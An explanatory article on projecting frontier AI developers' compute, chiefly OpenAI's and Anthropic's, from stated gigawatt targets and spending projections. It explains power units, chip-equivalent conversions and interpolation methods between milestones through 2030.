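# Projecting frontier AI developers' compute from their stated plans

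## What is being projected, and in which units

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI and a few others. Their models run on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that Google and Amazon design. Data centres hold these chips by the hundred thousand and use as much electricity as a city. The computing power the chips provide is called "compute". A developer with more compute can train larger models and serve more customers. Many AI forecasts therefore start from an estimate of how much compute each developer will have in later years.

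OpenAI has disclosed more capacity figures than any competitor, but even for OpenAI a forecaster has only three past values, two or three targets for future years and a few spending totals. Each of these is a milestone, meaning a stated or reported value of capacity or spending for a past or future date. The forecaster has to turn these milestones into a path with a value for every year to 2030.

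Different users of a compute projection need different quantities. Capability forecasters ask how large future training runs could be; *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects compute to the end of 2027 for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Grid planners need the electrical load, the subject of *Scaling Intelligence* (EPRI, 2025), a white paper from a research institute for the electricity industry. Regulators may also need to know how heavily chips are used, which European monitoring leaves out, according to *From Chips to Grids*, interface's policy paper on AI's energy demand. Investors care about compute as a guide to sales; OpenAI's finance chief argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that revenue "directly tracks available compute". Public plans freely mix gigawatts, chips, operations and dollars, which are separate quantities.

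### Gigawatts of what

Developers mostly state capacity in gigawatts (GW), a unit of electrical power, and the number depends on where the power is measured. An Nvidia H100, the GPU the industry uses as a standard for comparison, has a rated maximum of 700 watts. Including its share of the server's other components (ordinary processors, memory, networking) raises this to about 1,275 watts, a multiplier of 1.82 that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, takes from Nvidia's specifications. Switches and management machines between the servers bring the figure to about 1,450 watts. With cooling, lighting and electrical losses included, the building needs roughly 2,000 watts per H100. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for the remaining computing equipment and 1.4 for the building, or 2.44 in all.

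Two of these levels matter for plans. IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. Facility power is the capacity of the whole data centre, including cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is ordinarily the energy the whole building uses over some period divided by the energy its computers use. A capacity estimate needs the ratio at full load, called "peak PUE", which is slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Across the 96 sites in its database, Epoch AI counts 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power.

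A site consumes less electricity than its capacity implies, because idle time and maintenance typically hold average draw to 60–80% of capacity. At 70%, 1 GW of facility power comes to about 6.1 terawatt-hours a year. Grid planners need the peak to size a connection and the average to estimate fuel use or emissions.

Companies often don't say whether their power figures refer to IT power or facility power. Friar, for example, gave OpenAI's capacity for 2023, 2024 and 2025 in gigawatts without specifying which she meant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the probability that she meant IT power at 90%, partly because the technology industry usually quotes power that way and partly because the facility reading would imply that OpenAI got surprisingly few chips for the money it spent. That reasoning seems sound. If she meant facility power, the estimate of OpenAI's chips falls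 by up to about 30%.

### From power to chips to operations

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak operations per second. The comparison usually uses 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The number of H100e that a gigawatt can power varies widely by chip, as these figures from Epoch AI show.

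| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

A developer's compute fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given date, whether it owns or rents them. The first step from a power figure to a fleet is then

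Fleet (H100e) = IT power (GW) × H100e per GW.

The second factor has to describe the whole fleet, because cloud contracts commonly run for several years, which keeps old chips in service beside new ones. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's medians imply roughly 900,000 H100e per GW, well below the figure for an all-GB200 fleet. Epoch AI estimates the fleet at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, which is wide given that OpenAI has disclosed its power.

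Newer chips also make a developer's H100e grow faster than its gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's H100e roughly quadrupled each year while its gigawatts tripled. A forecaster who applies one unit's growth rate to the other makes an error that compounds every year.

A fleet is a capacity to compute, and what trains a model is the computation itself, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The second step is

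Operations = average fleet (H100e) × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × seconds × utilisation.

Utilisation here means the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. If 1 GW of IT power runs 900,000 H100e, the chips can perform at most 1.8 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 30% utilisation, they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year (31.5 million seconds).

Utilisation is the least certain term in the formula. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for ordinary training and less for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scored attempts and spends much of the time generating them. Dean uses 30% in one table and 40% in a chart of the same forecast. Utilisation also differs from the 60–80% of electrical capacity mentioned above, because a chip can draw most of its rated power while it waits for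 data.

Compute totals are also easy to misread when they assume different numerical precisions. Dean counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast as 8-bit ones, so his totals are half what the 8-bit formula gives for the same chips. H100e also doesn't measure memory performance, and generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. When Dean estimates how many copies of a model a fleet could run, he uses a unit of memory bandwidth instead of H100e.

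### Levels, averages, totals and dollars

The formula for operations uses the average fleet size over the period, but capacity targets usually refer to the end of a year. These figures differ widely when a fleet is growing fast. Dean estimated that OpenAI rented an average of 250,000 H100s through 2024 and had 460,000 by December. Epoch AI's later estimate for that December is lower, at about 385,000 H100e. If a quantity grows smoothly by a factor *g* within a year, its average is (1 − 1/*g*)/ln *g* of its final level. For a quadrupling, that is 54%, which matches the ratio of Dean's two estimates.

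Suppose a developer plans to double its fleet during 2027, from 1 GW to 2 GW of IT power. A local newspaper working from the grid connections reports 2.8 GW, which is the facility power at the end of the year with a peak PUE of 1.4. An analyst who wants the year's training capacity uses average IT power, which is 1.4 GW. Both figures correctly describe the same plan, though the first is twice the second.

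A compute bill for a calendar year reflects the average fleet, so a forecaster who wants the year-end fleet must first estimate the annual rate of spending in December. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI fits a growth curve through both totals and estimates a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. It then divides that rate by $1.95 per H100e-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 209,000 H100e. Using the 2024 total instead would have given 146,000.

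Contracts and investment pledges are generally stated in cumulative dollars, which cover several years at once. The cloud company CoreWeave's $14.2 billion deal with Meta, for example, runs to the end of 2031 and came to about $2.3 billion a year when it was signed. Capital cost is a different measure, the amount the owner of a data centre pays to build and equip it. A developer that rents the data centre repays this cost over years through its bills. Epoch AI puts capital cost at $38 billion per GW of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking, or typically $30 billion per GW of facility power. A $300 billion programme would therefore pay for about 8 GW measured as IT power, or 10 GW measured as facility power.

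### Whose chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google, by contrast, owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it also rents chips to customers and uses them for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, used around 1.6 million, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Totals that add owners' chips to users' chips will count some twice. For example, SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it.

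Partner-hosted compute is harder to assign to a developer. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, on chips that OpenAI does not control and cannot switch to research. Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's and, before 2026, booked only a fifth of the sales. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it includes partner-hosted chips in Anthropic's total and tries to exclude them from OpenAI's. This is defensible for each company alone, but it makes the comparison between them slightly uneven. Whether these chips are counted changes either estimate by perhaps 10–25%.

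### From announced to operational

Published figures differ most because they count projects at different stages. Announced capacity is what a company says it intends to build. Contracted capacity is covered by a signed agreement but may not be built yet. The next stage is capacity under construction, and the last is operational capacity, which has chips installed, powered and in use.

CoreWeave's active, contracted and targeted power differ widely. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* reports that in mid-2026 the company had about 1.5 GW of active power and 3.7 GW under contract. Its target was 8 GW by 2030, according to Fortune (2026), which is more than five times its active power. Forecasters also can't use a fixed ratio to convert contracted power to active power, because the ratio changes. Nine months earlier, CoreWeave had 590 megawatts (MW) active and 2.9 GW under contract, according to its *Q3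 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), so the ratio of contracted to active power fell from nearly five to about two and a half.

The wording of an announcement often shows which stage it concerns. When OpenAI and Nvidia announced a 10 GW partnership, OpenAI wrote that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as the systems are installed. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* reported that the company had passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. "Securing" cannot mean operating, because OpenAI's entire fleet came to less than 2 GW four months earlier.

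Even a single site can have buildings at several stages. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI recorded two operational buildings in March 2026, with 206 MW of IT power, 288 MW of facility power and about 255,000 H100e. Two more buildings looked complete but were not fully running, and work continued on others. Chips also take time to get from the factory to the rack. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's figures, about 16 million of those were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

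Two measures describe this progress. The delivery rate is the share of announced capacity that is operational by the announced date. Lead time is the time from the decision to invest in compute to its first use. It is long, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes planning that has to begin years before anyone needs the capacity.

### What a fleet does

Developers split their compute between inference (running trained models to answer requests) and research (experiments and training). Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half its compute for each in 2025. At the developers for which estimates exist, the final training run, which produces the model for release, uses a minority of research compute. The rest goes to small-scale experiments, generating synthetic data (text that models write to train other models), and training models that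 are never released.

A fleet is therefore much bigger than the largest training run. Dean estimated that in 2024 OpenAI might have made one large run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for four months. That is 12% of the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP he estimated its whole fleet could perform that year. Location also limits the size of a run, because chips that train one model together need fast connections, and a fleet is spread across many sites rented from several companies. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, which in March 2026 held the equivalent of about 15% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had the previous December.

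Forecasters sometimes also give the size of a single run in H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* suggests that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years if trends hold. This figure covers only the chips working on one model, so the developer's whole fleet would have to be larger.

### Growth factors and doubling times

The annual growth factor is a quantity at the end of a year divided by the same quantity a year earlier. When Friar writes that compute "grew 3X", she means a factor of 3, which is growth of 200%; spending that rises 70% has a factor of 1.7. Over several years the average factor is a root: a fleet that grows ninefold in two years has an average factor of 3. The doubling time follows from the factor *g*:

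Doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*.

An annual growth factor of 2 means doubling every 12 months, a factor of 3 means doubling every 7.6 months, and a factor of 4 means doubling every 6 months.

Growth factors are different from annual additions, which are the capacity a developer adds in a year, measured in gigawatts or H100e. A fleet that ends four successive years at 2, 6, 12 and 20 GW has growth factors of 3, 2 and 1.7 and annual additions of 4, 6 and 8 GW. Its growth factor falls each year, even though the developer has to find more land, power and chips for each year's addition than for the last.

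## Capacity targets in gigawatts and the path between them

Friar put OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Her text gives only the years, but OpenAI's chart of the same series shows "ending" capacity and marks the 2025 value as an estimate, so Epoch AI treats all three as year-end figures. Epoch AI also measured the chart's bars, but their heights matched the rounded labels and gave no extra precision.

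Earlier reporting roughly agrees. According to The Information, OpenAI had 230 MW at the start of 2024, which rounds to Friar's 0.2 GW. The same outlet reported that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with about 2.4 GW of capacity running Nvidia chips, about a quarter more than the 1.9 GW OpenAI later disclosed. Some of that capacity may have been delayed until 2026. The 2.4 GW may also have been facility power and the 1.9 GW IT power, since their ratio, 1.26, is a typical PUE.

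OpenAI's figures for future years come from a memo it sent to investors in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) describes the memo as claiming a lead in computing. OpenAI expected "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 and was "planning 30GW by 2030", a phrase that taekim's newsletter quotes from the memo in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI has also published the 30 GW target in a graphic, which Converge Digest describes.

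OpenAI wrote in the memo that it had identified more than 8 GW of capacity. An unnamed source told taekim that the company saw a way to get another 14 GW. That makes 22 GW, which leaves 8 GW of the target not even tentatively identified. The 2027 figure also looks hard to reach. If the 8 GW came on top of the 1.9 GW already running, the total was about 10 GW, the lowest value that "low double-digit" allows. If the 8 GW included the running capacity, OpenAI still had to find at least 2 GW and switch it on within 21 months.

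The 30 GW target appears to be the latest. Three weeks after the memo, OpenAI reported that it had added more than 3 GW to its secured US capacity in 90 days and was looking at sites beyond its earlier 10 GW goal, but it gave no new total. In November 2026 Friar said the US expansion would go ahead, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* gives no new capacity figure. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in August that OpenAI had committed to a different number, 12 GW by 2030. He was presumably counting only systems with Nvidia chips, because OpenAI also has agreements with other chip suppliers.

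These figures are easy to misdate from press accounts. Quartz (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI expected to reach the low double digits "within a year", which would mean by spring 2027. To have 12 GW by then, OpenAI would have to grow more than fourfold a year. The 1.9 GW figure is for the end of 2025, but many readers saw it in articles from April 2026, when OpenAI's capacity was presumably already higher. Dating it to April raises the growth needed to reach 12 GW by the end of 2027 from 2.5x to 2.9x a year. Treating it as the average for 2025 is a larger error, since at that year's growth rate it would imply about 3.2 GW in December.

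### Anthropic's capacity, as estimated by OpenAI

In the same memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027. These are a competitor's estimates, but some articles present them as Anthropic's own plans. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, writes that Anthropic "is only planning for" 7 to 8 GW.

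OpenAI wanted to show investors that it was ahead ("our ramp is materially ahead and widening"), so it had a motive to choose low numbers for Anthropic. The 2025 estimate is nevertheless consistent with what is known about Anthropic's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, had over 600 MW of IT power in late 2025. The campus used only Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. If Trainium2 made up half of a 1.4 GW fleet, Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed, which is plausible because Anthropic was by far the largest outside customer for those chips.

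The 1.4 GW estimate fits spending less well, since Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 GW is about 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, in which case the annual bill would understate its December capacity. It may also pay less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's. Epoch AI therefore gives the 1.4 GW a wide 90% interval, from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It converts the estimate to 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

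The estimates for later years are less reliable. Growth from 1.4 GW to 7 or 8 GW in two years is 2.2x to 2.4x a year, slower than OpenAI plans to grow. Some outside analysts cited by Epoch AI forecast 5 to 6 GW for Anthropic by the end of 2026, well above OpenAI's estimate of 3 to 4 GW. Anthropic also signed several large compute deals after OpenAI sent the memo, including its lease of the Colossus 1 data centre. The 7 to 8 GW figure is better used as a low case for Anthropic than as a central estimate.

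### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI converted OpenAI's three capacity figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and its September model gave nearly the same results. OpenAI has not published which chips it rents, so Epoch AI has to infer them.

Epoch AI infers chip counts from the capacity added each year. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI assumes that new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales. In Epoch AI's example, a developer adds 100 MW in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s, at 1,500 watts each, and a million of the older A100s, at 1,000 watts each. H100s account for 60% of the total wattage of the chips sold, so the developer gets 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s. Dividing each share by the watts per chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100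 gives H100e.

The mix of chips matters because chips became much more efficient over these years. Epoch AI's round figures imply about 500,000 H100e per GW at the end of 2023, 670,000 a year later and 900,000 at the end of 2025. The 1.3 GW that OpenAI added in 2025 brought roughly 1.3 million H100e, or a million per GW. That is between the H100's 690,000 and the GB200's 1.21 million, which suggests around two thirds of the new power went to GB200s and other chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The exact share depends on the delay between Nvidia recording a sale and the chips entering service, which Epoch AI assumes is between half a quarter and two quarters. Blackwell sales began only around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means fewer Blackwell chips in OpenAI's fleet by December 2025.

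Epoch AI handles these unknowns with a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws a value for every uncertain input and computes the resulting fleet. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the published intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. Besides the delay, the model varies the power that networking and other equipment need, the accuracy of OpenAI's own figure (from 10% too high to 20% too low) and the rounding. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW can hide an error of 50 MW, which is less than 3% of 1.9 GW but a quarter of the 2023 figure of 0.2 GW. OpenAI's growth in 2024 is therefore much less certain than "3X" suggests. If the starting point is The Information's 230 MW, growth was 2.6x.

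The assumption that OpenAI quoted IT power has the largest effect. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the total would be up to about 30% lower if OpenAI meant facility power instead. Its September documentation gives just over 1 million H100e for that case, a cut of about 40%. The larger cut would require rather inefficient buildings, with a PUE near the top of the 1.1 to 1.7 range that the model allows.

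As a separate check, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending, using the same method it used for Anthropic's 2024 fleet. This gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, 6% below the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024 it gave 506,000, about a third above the power-based estimate, though the intervals overlap. Since the two methods share almost no inputs, their agreement for 2025 is good evidence that the IT reading is right.

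Neither method is likely to include the chips that Microsoft hosts. Adding 25% for them would bring the fleet at the end of 2025 to about 2.2 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI gave 50% as an upper bound for this addition.

For future years, converting added capacity to H100e is safer than converting total capacity, and Epoch AI does the same for past years. Suppose OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027. At the 2025 average of 900,000 H100e per GW, that is 10.8 million H100e. If the 2025 fleet stays in service and all 10.1 GW of new capacity consists of GB200s, the total is about 14 million, and newer chips would raise it further.

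### Filling the years between milestones

Interpolation means choosing a curve through the known points. Suppose capacity is *C₀* at one milestone and *C₁* at the next, *h* years later. At any date in between, let *s* be the fraction of the interval that has passed.

Linear interpolation adds the same number of gigawatts every year:

Capacity = *C₀* + *s* × (*C₁* − *C₀*).

Constant growth multiplies capacity by the same factor every year:

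Capacity = *C₀* × (*C₁*/*C₀*)^*s*, with an annual growth factor of (*C₁*/*C₀*)^(1/*h*).

A constant growth rate fits OpenAI's past better than linear growth, because its capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Linear growth is a natural assumption once builders, grid connections or chip factories limit how much a developer can add in a year.

As an example, the paths below are calculated from OpenAI's milestones. They are not forecasts by OpenAI or Epoch AI, and they take "by 2030" to mean the end of 2030. To grow from 1.9 GW to 30 GW in five years at a constant rate, OpenAI would have to multiply its capacity by 15.8^(1/5), or about 1.74, each year. It would then have 5.7 GW at the end of 2027. But OpenAI told investors to expect low double digits that year, the only intermediate value it has given. Epoch AI illustrates this with 12 GW, about twice what constant growth gives. On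 the constant-growth path, OpenAI would also have to add 12.7 GW, over 40% of its final fleet, in 2030 alone.

The projection has to include the 2027 milestone. With it, capacity grows by about 2.5x a year until the end of 2027 and by 1.36x a year afterwards. Both rates are slower than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025, but most of the slowdown comes after 2027.

### The false dip in 2028

Joining two stretches of constant growth creates a new problem, a dip in annual additions in 2028. Additions rise from 2.9 GW in 2026 to 7.2 GW in 2027, fall to 4.3 GW in 2028, and then recover to 5.8 GW in 2029 and 7.9 GW in 2030. Nothing OpenAI has stated suggests that it plans to pause construction in 2028, though a reader might infer this from the path.

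The dip comes from the sudden change in growth rate at the milestone. On 31 December 2027 the path is adding capacity at about 11 GW a year, because growth at a constant percentage rate adds the most capacity at the end of a stretch. The next day it is adding 3.7 GW a year. Builders, utilities and chip suppliers don't change pace that abruptly, and the break falls on that date only because there is a milestone for it.

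Linear interpolation between the same milestones adds about 5 GW in each of 2026 and 2027, then 6 GW in each of the following years. This removes the dip, but the rate of building jumps abruptly at the start. OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025, so it would have to build nearly four times as fast from the first day of 2026 and hold that pace for two years. Its capacity would grow by a factor of 3.7 in 2026 and 1.7 in 2027.

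A smooth monotone curve avoids sudden changes of pace. "Monotone" means that the curve never falls while the milestones rise. An ordinary smooth curve through a few points can overshoot and then come back down, which for a data centre fleet would mean switching off capacity that nobody plans to switch off. The most common remedy is monotone cubic interpolation, which numerical software often calls PCHIP. It first sets a slope at each milestone, in gigawatts per year. If average annual additions were *d₁* over the *h₁* years before the milestone and *d₂* over the *h₂* years after it, the slope is a weighted harmonic mean:

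Slope = 3(*h₁* + *h₂*) / [(*h₁* + 2*h₂*)/*d₁* + (2*h₁* + *h₂*)/*d₂*].

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values, and this prevents the overshoot. At the end of 2025, where additions average 1.3 GW a year before and 5.05 GW after, the slope is 1.9 GW a year. At the end of 2027 it is 5.5. With slopes *m₀* and *m₁* at the two ends of an interval, the curve between them is

Capacity = *C₀*(1 + 2*s*)(1 − *s*)² + *C₁s*²(3 − 2*s*) + *h* × *s*(1 − *s*)[*m₀*(1 − *s*) − *m₁s*].

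The table gives year-end capacity in gigawatts for each path, with the year's addition in brackets. Every path starts from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth without the 2027 milestone | 3.3 (+1.4) | 5.7 (+2.4) | 9.9 (+4.2) | 17.3 (+7.3) | 30 (+12.7) |
| Constant growth between milestones | 4.8 (+2.9) | 12 (+7.2) | 16.3 (+4.3) | 22.1 (+5.8) | 30 (+7.9) |
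| Linear between milestones | 6.95 (+5.05) | 12 (+5.05) | 18 (+6) | 24 (+6) | 30 (+6) |
| Monotone cubic | 6.1 (+4.2) | 12 (+5.9) | 17.6 (+5.6) | 23.6 (+6.0) | 30 (+6.4) |

With the monotone cubic, annual additions still dip slightly in 2028, from 5.9 to 5.6 GW, because the method guarantees only that total capacity never falls. This 0.3 GW difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the 12 GW figure, so it isn't meaningful.

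The curve is least reliable at its ends. A forecaster might reasonably prefer to interpolate the logarithm of capacity, since past growth was exponential. Applied to the logarithm in the usual software, the same method adds 7.5 GW in 2029 and only 3.7 GW in 2030. There is no milestone after 2030 to set the final slope, so the software uses its default rule for endpoints, which gives a slope of zero with these numbers. That default is why the curve appears to show OpenAI ceasing to build.

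The paths that use the 2027 milestone differ most in 2026, where they range from 4.8 to nearly 7 GW. Analysts cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. This favours a value between those given by constant growth and the monotone cubic, and suggests that the linear path rises too fast. Adding a milestone, even an uncertain third-party estimate like this one, improves the path more than using a more sophisticated curve. With 5.5 GW as the milestone for the end of 2026, OpenAI adds 3.6 GW in 2026 and 6.5 GW in 2027.

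### Why an S-curve cannot find its own ceiling

Growth of 2.5x a year has to end at some point, so it is tempting to fit an S-curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve:

Capacity = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*ₘ))).

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the early growth rate and *t*ₘ is the date at which capacity reaches half of *K*. A forecaster who could estimate *K* would know the fleet's eventual size and when additions will peak.

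OpenAI's three past values can't determine the ceiling, *K*. Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is almost identical to exponential growth, so early data contain very little information about *K*. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so it can fit three values exactly, but the fit to 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW has a ceiling of minus 15 GW. The ceiling is negative because the growth factor rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2, while on a true logistic it can only fall. Rounding alone can change the result greatly. The ceiling is 76 GW if the 2024 figure was 0.62 GW, but 13 GW if it was 0.64 GW, which also rounds to 0.6.

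Adding the future milestones seems to solve the problem and to show how OpenAI's capacity grows. The logistic through 1.9, 12 and 30 GW has a ceiling of about 32 GW. Extended backwards, it gives 0.64 GW for 2024 and 0.21 GW for 2023, so it matches all five numbers after rounding.

The logistic curve's ceiling comes almost entirely from the last target. If OpenAI had announced 40 GW instead of 30, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 45 GW. The curve levels off just above 30 GW because the list of milestones stops there, but OpenAI has never described 30 GW as its final size. The assumed shape also determines when additions peak. On this logistic they are 3.3, 6.8, 8.7, 6.3 and 3.0 GW, with the peak in 2028, whereas linear interpolation through the same milestones has no peak. A ceiling has to be based on evidence about money, power or chip supply, which would let a forecaster set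 the ceiling *K* directly and see what path follows.

### How much the vague wording matters

"Low double-digit" and "by 2030" each leave the planned capacity uncertain by several gigawatts. Epoch AI gives 12 GW only as an example of "low double-digit", which could also mean 10 or even 15 GW. "By 2030" could mean by the end of 2030 or by its first day, a year earlier. Press reports don't settle which is meant. Mujtaba's *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030* uses both "by 2030" and "by the end of this decade", which many people would take to mean December 2029.

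The next table gives the average annual additions, in gigawatts, under each combination.

| Capacity at the end of 2027 | 2026–27 | After 2027, with 30 GW at the end of 2030 | After 2027, with 30 GW at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 4.05 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 12 GW | 5.05 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 GW | 6.55 | 5 | 7.5 |

The growth factor falls after 2027 in every case. With 12 GW, it drops from 2.5 to 1.36 under the later deadline, or to 1.58 under the earlier one. A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that OpenAI's stated plans imply slower proportional growth from 2028.

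It is unclear from the plans whether OpenAI's annual capacity additions would rise or fall after 2027. If the 30 GW is due at the end of 2030, average additions rise only if capacity in 2027 is below about 13 GW. Under the earlier deadline the threshold is about 16 GW, so additions rise on any reasonable reading of "low double-digit". The uncertainty matters to anyone planning land, power and chip orders, which depend on annual additions.

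The earlier deadline also changes the simplest calculation. Growing from 1.9 GW to 30 GW in four years at a constant rate requires 2.0x growth a year, which would put OpenAI at 7.6 GW at the end of 2027, still well short of double digits. The earlier deadline also leaves no milestone for the end of 2030. Starting from 12 GW in 2027, OpenAI would reach 39 GW by the end of 2030 if it kept adding 9 GW a year, or 47 GW if it kept growing 1.58x a year.

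## Spending projections given to investors

OpenAI has also told investors how much it expects to spend on compute. These projections give a second way to estimate how its compute will grow through 2030, because a fleet that grows faster costs more. But OpenAI has revised the totals several times, and press reports often leave out which years a total covers or what it includes.

### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

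| Reported | Total | Years covered | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $450 billion | up to 2030 | rented servers, including $100 billion for reserves | projections obtained by The Information |
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | no end date in later reports | 30 GW of computing | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | through 2030, no start year | compute | an unnamed source |
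| Early 2026 | $665 billion | through 2030 | training and running models | internal documents |
| July 2026 | about $750 billion | through 2030, no start year | computing power | an unnamed source |
| September 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026 to the end of 2030 | computing power and infrastructure | company presentation from July |

Altman's $1.4 trillion, unlike the other figures, is probably the capital cost of building and equipping data centers. The Business Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*, a Reuters report, links it to developing 30 GW. That comes to about $47 billion per GW, not far above Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion to build and equip a gigawatt of IT power. OpenAI would mostly repay this capital cost through rent, much of it after 2030. The venture investor Tunguz spread $1.15 trillion of OpenAI's announced deals over the years to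 2035, with $500 billion falling after 2030.

The fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cut its building plans by more than half. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, Altman's $1.4 trillion figure had raised doubts about OpenAI's finances, and Friar gave investors the $600 billion figure to reassure them. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes internal documents from early 2026 that give a similar figure, $665 billion, and these are better evidence than an unnamed source.

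By July the projection had risen to $750 billion, an increase the Journal attributes to new agreements with cloud providers. The $856 billion comes from a July presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI is unlikely to have raised its plan by another $106 billion within weeks. Some of the difference is probably in what the figures cover, because the larger one includes "infrastructure". Stan raises the same doubt about comparing the $856 billion with February's $600 billion.

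Only the $856 billion projection for compute spending has a definite period. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) gives $840 billion of revenue and $278 billion of cash burn for 2026 to 2030. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* adds $262 billion of other spending. Subtracting the compute and other spending from revenue gives exactly the reported burn, so the $856 billion must cover the same five years.

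Cash burn is spending minus revenue, and reporters sometimes confuse it with spending. The $115 billion in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) is cash burn. Reuters likewise wrote that OpenAI "spent" $8 billion in 2025, although its compute bill alone was about $16 billion.

### OpenAI's own yearly figures

In September 2025 The Information published OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending for each year to 2030. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this forecast to project AI capabilities. They converted the dollars to operations and projected that OpenAI's compute would grow at about its 2018–2025 rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They show the yearly values only in a chart.

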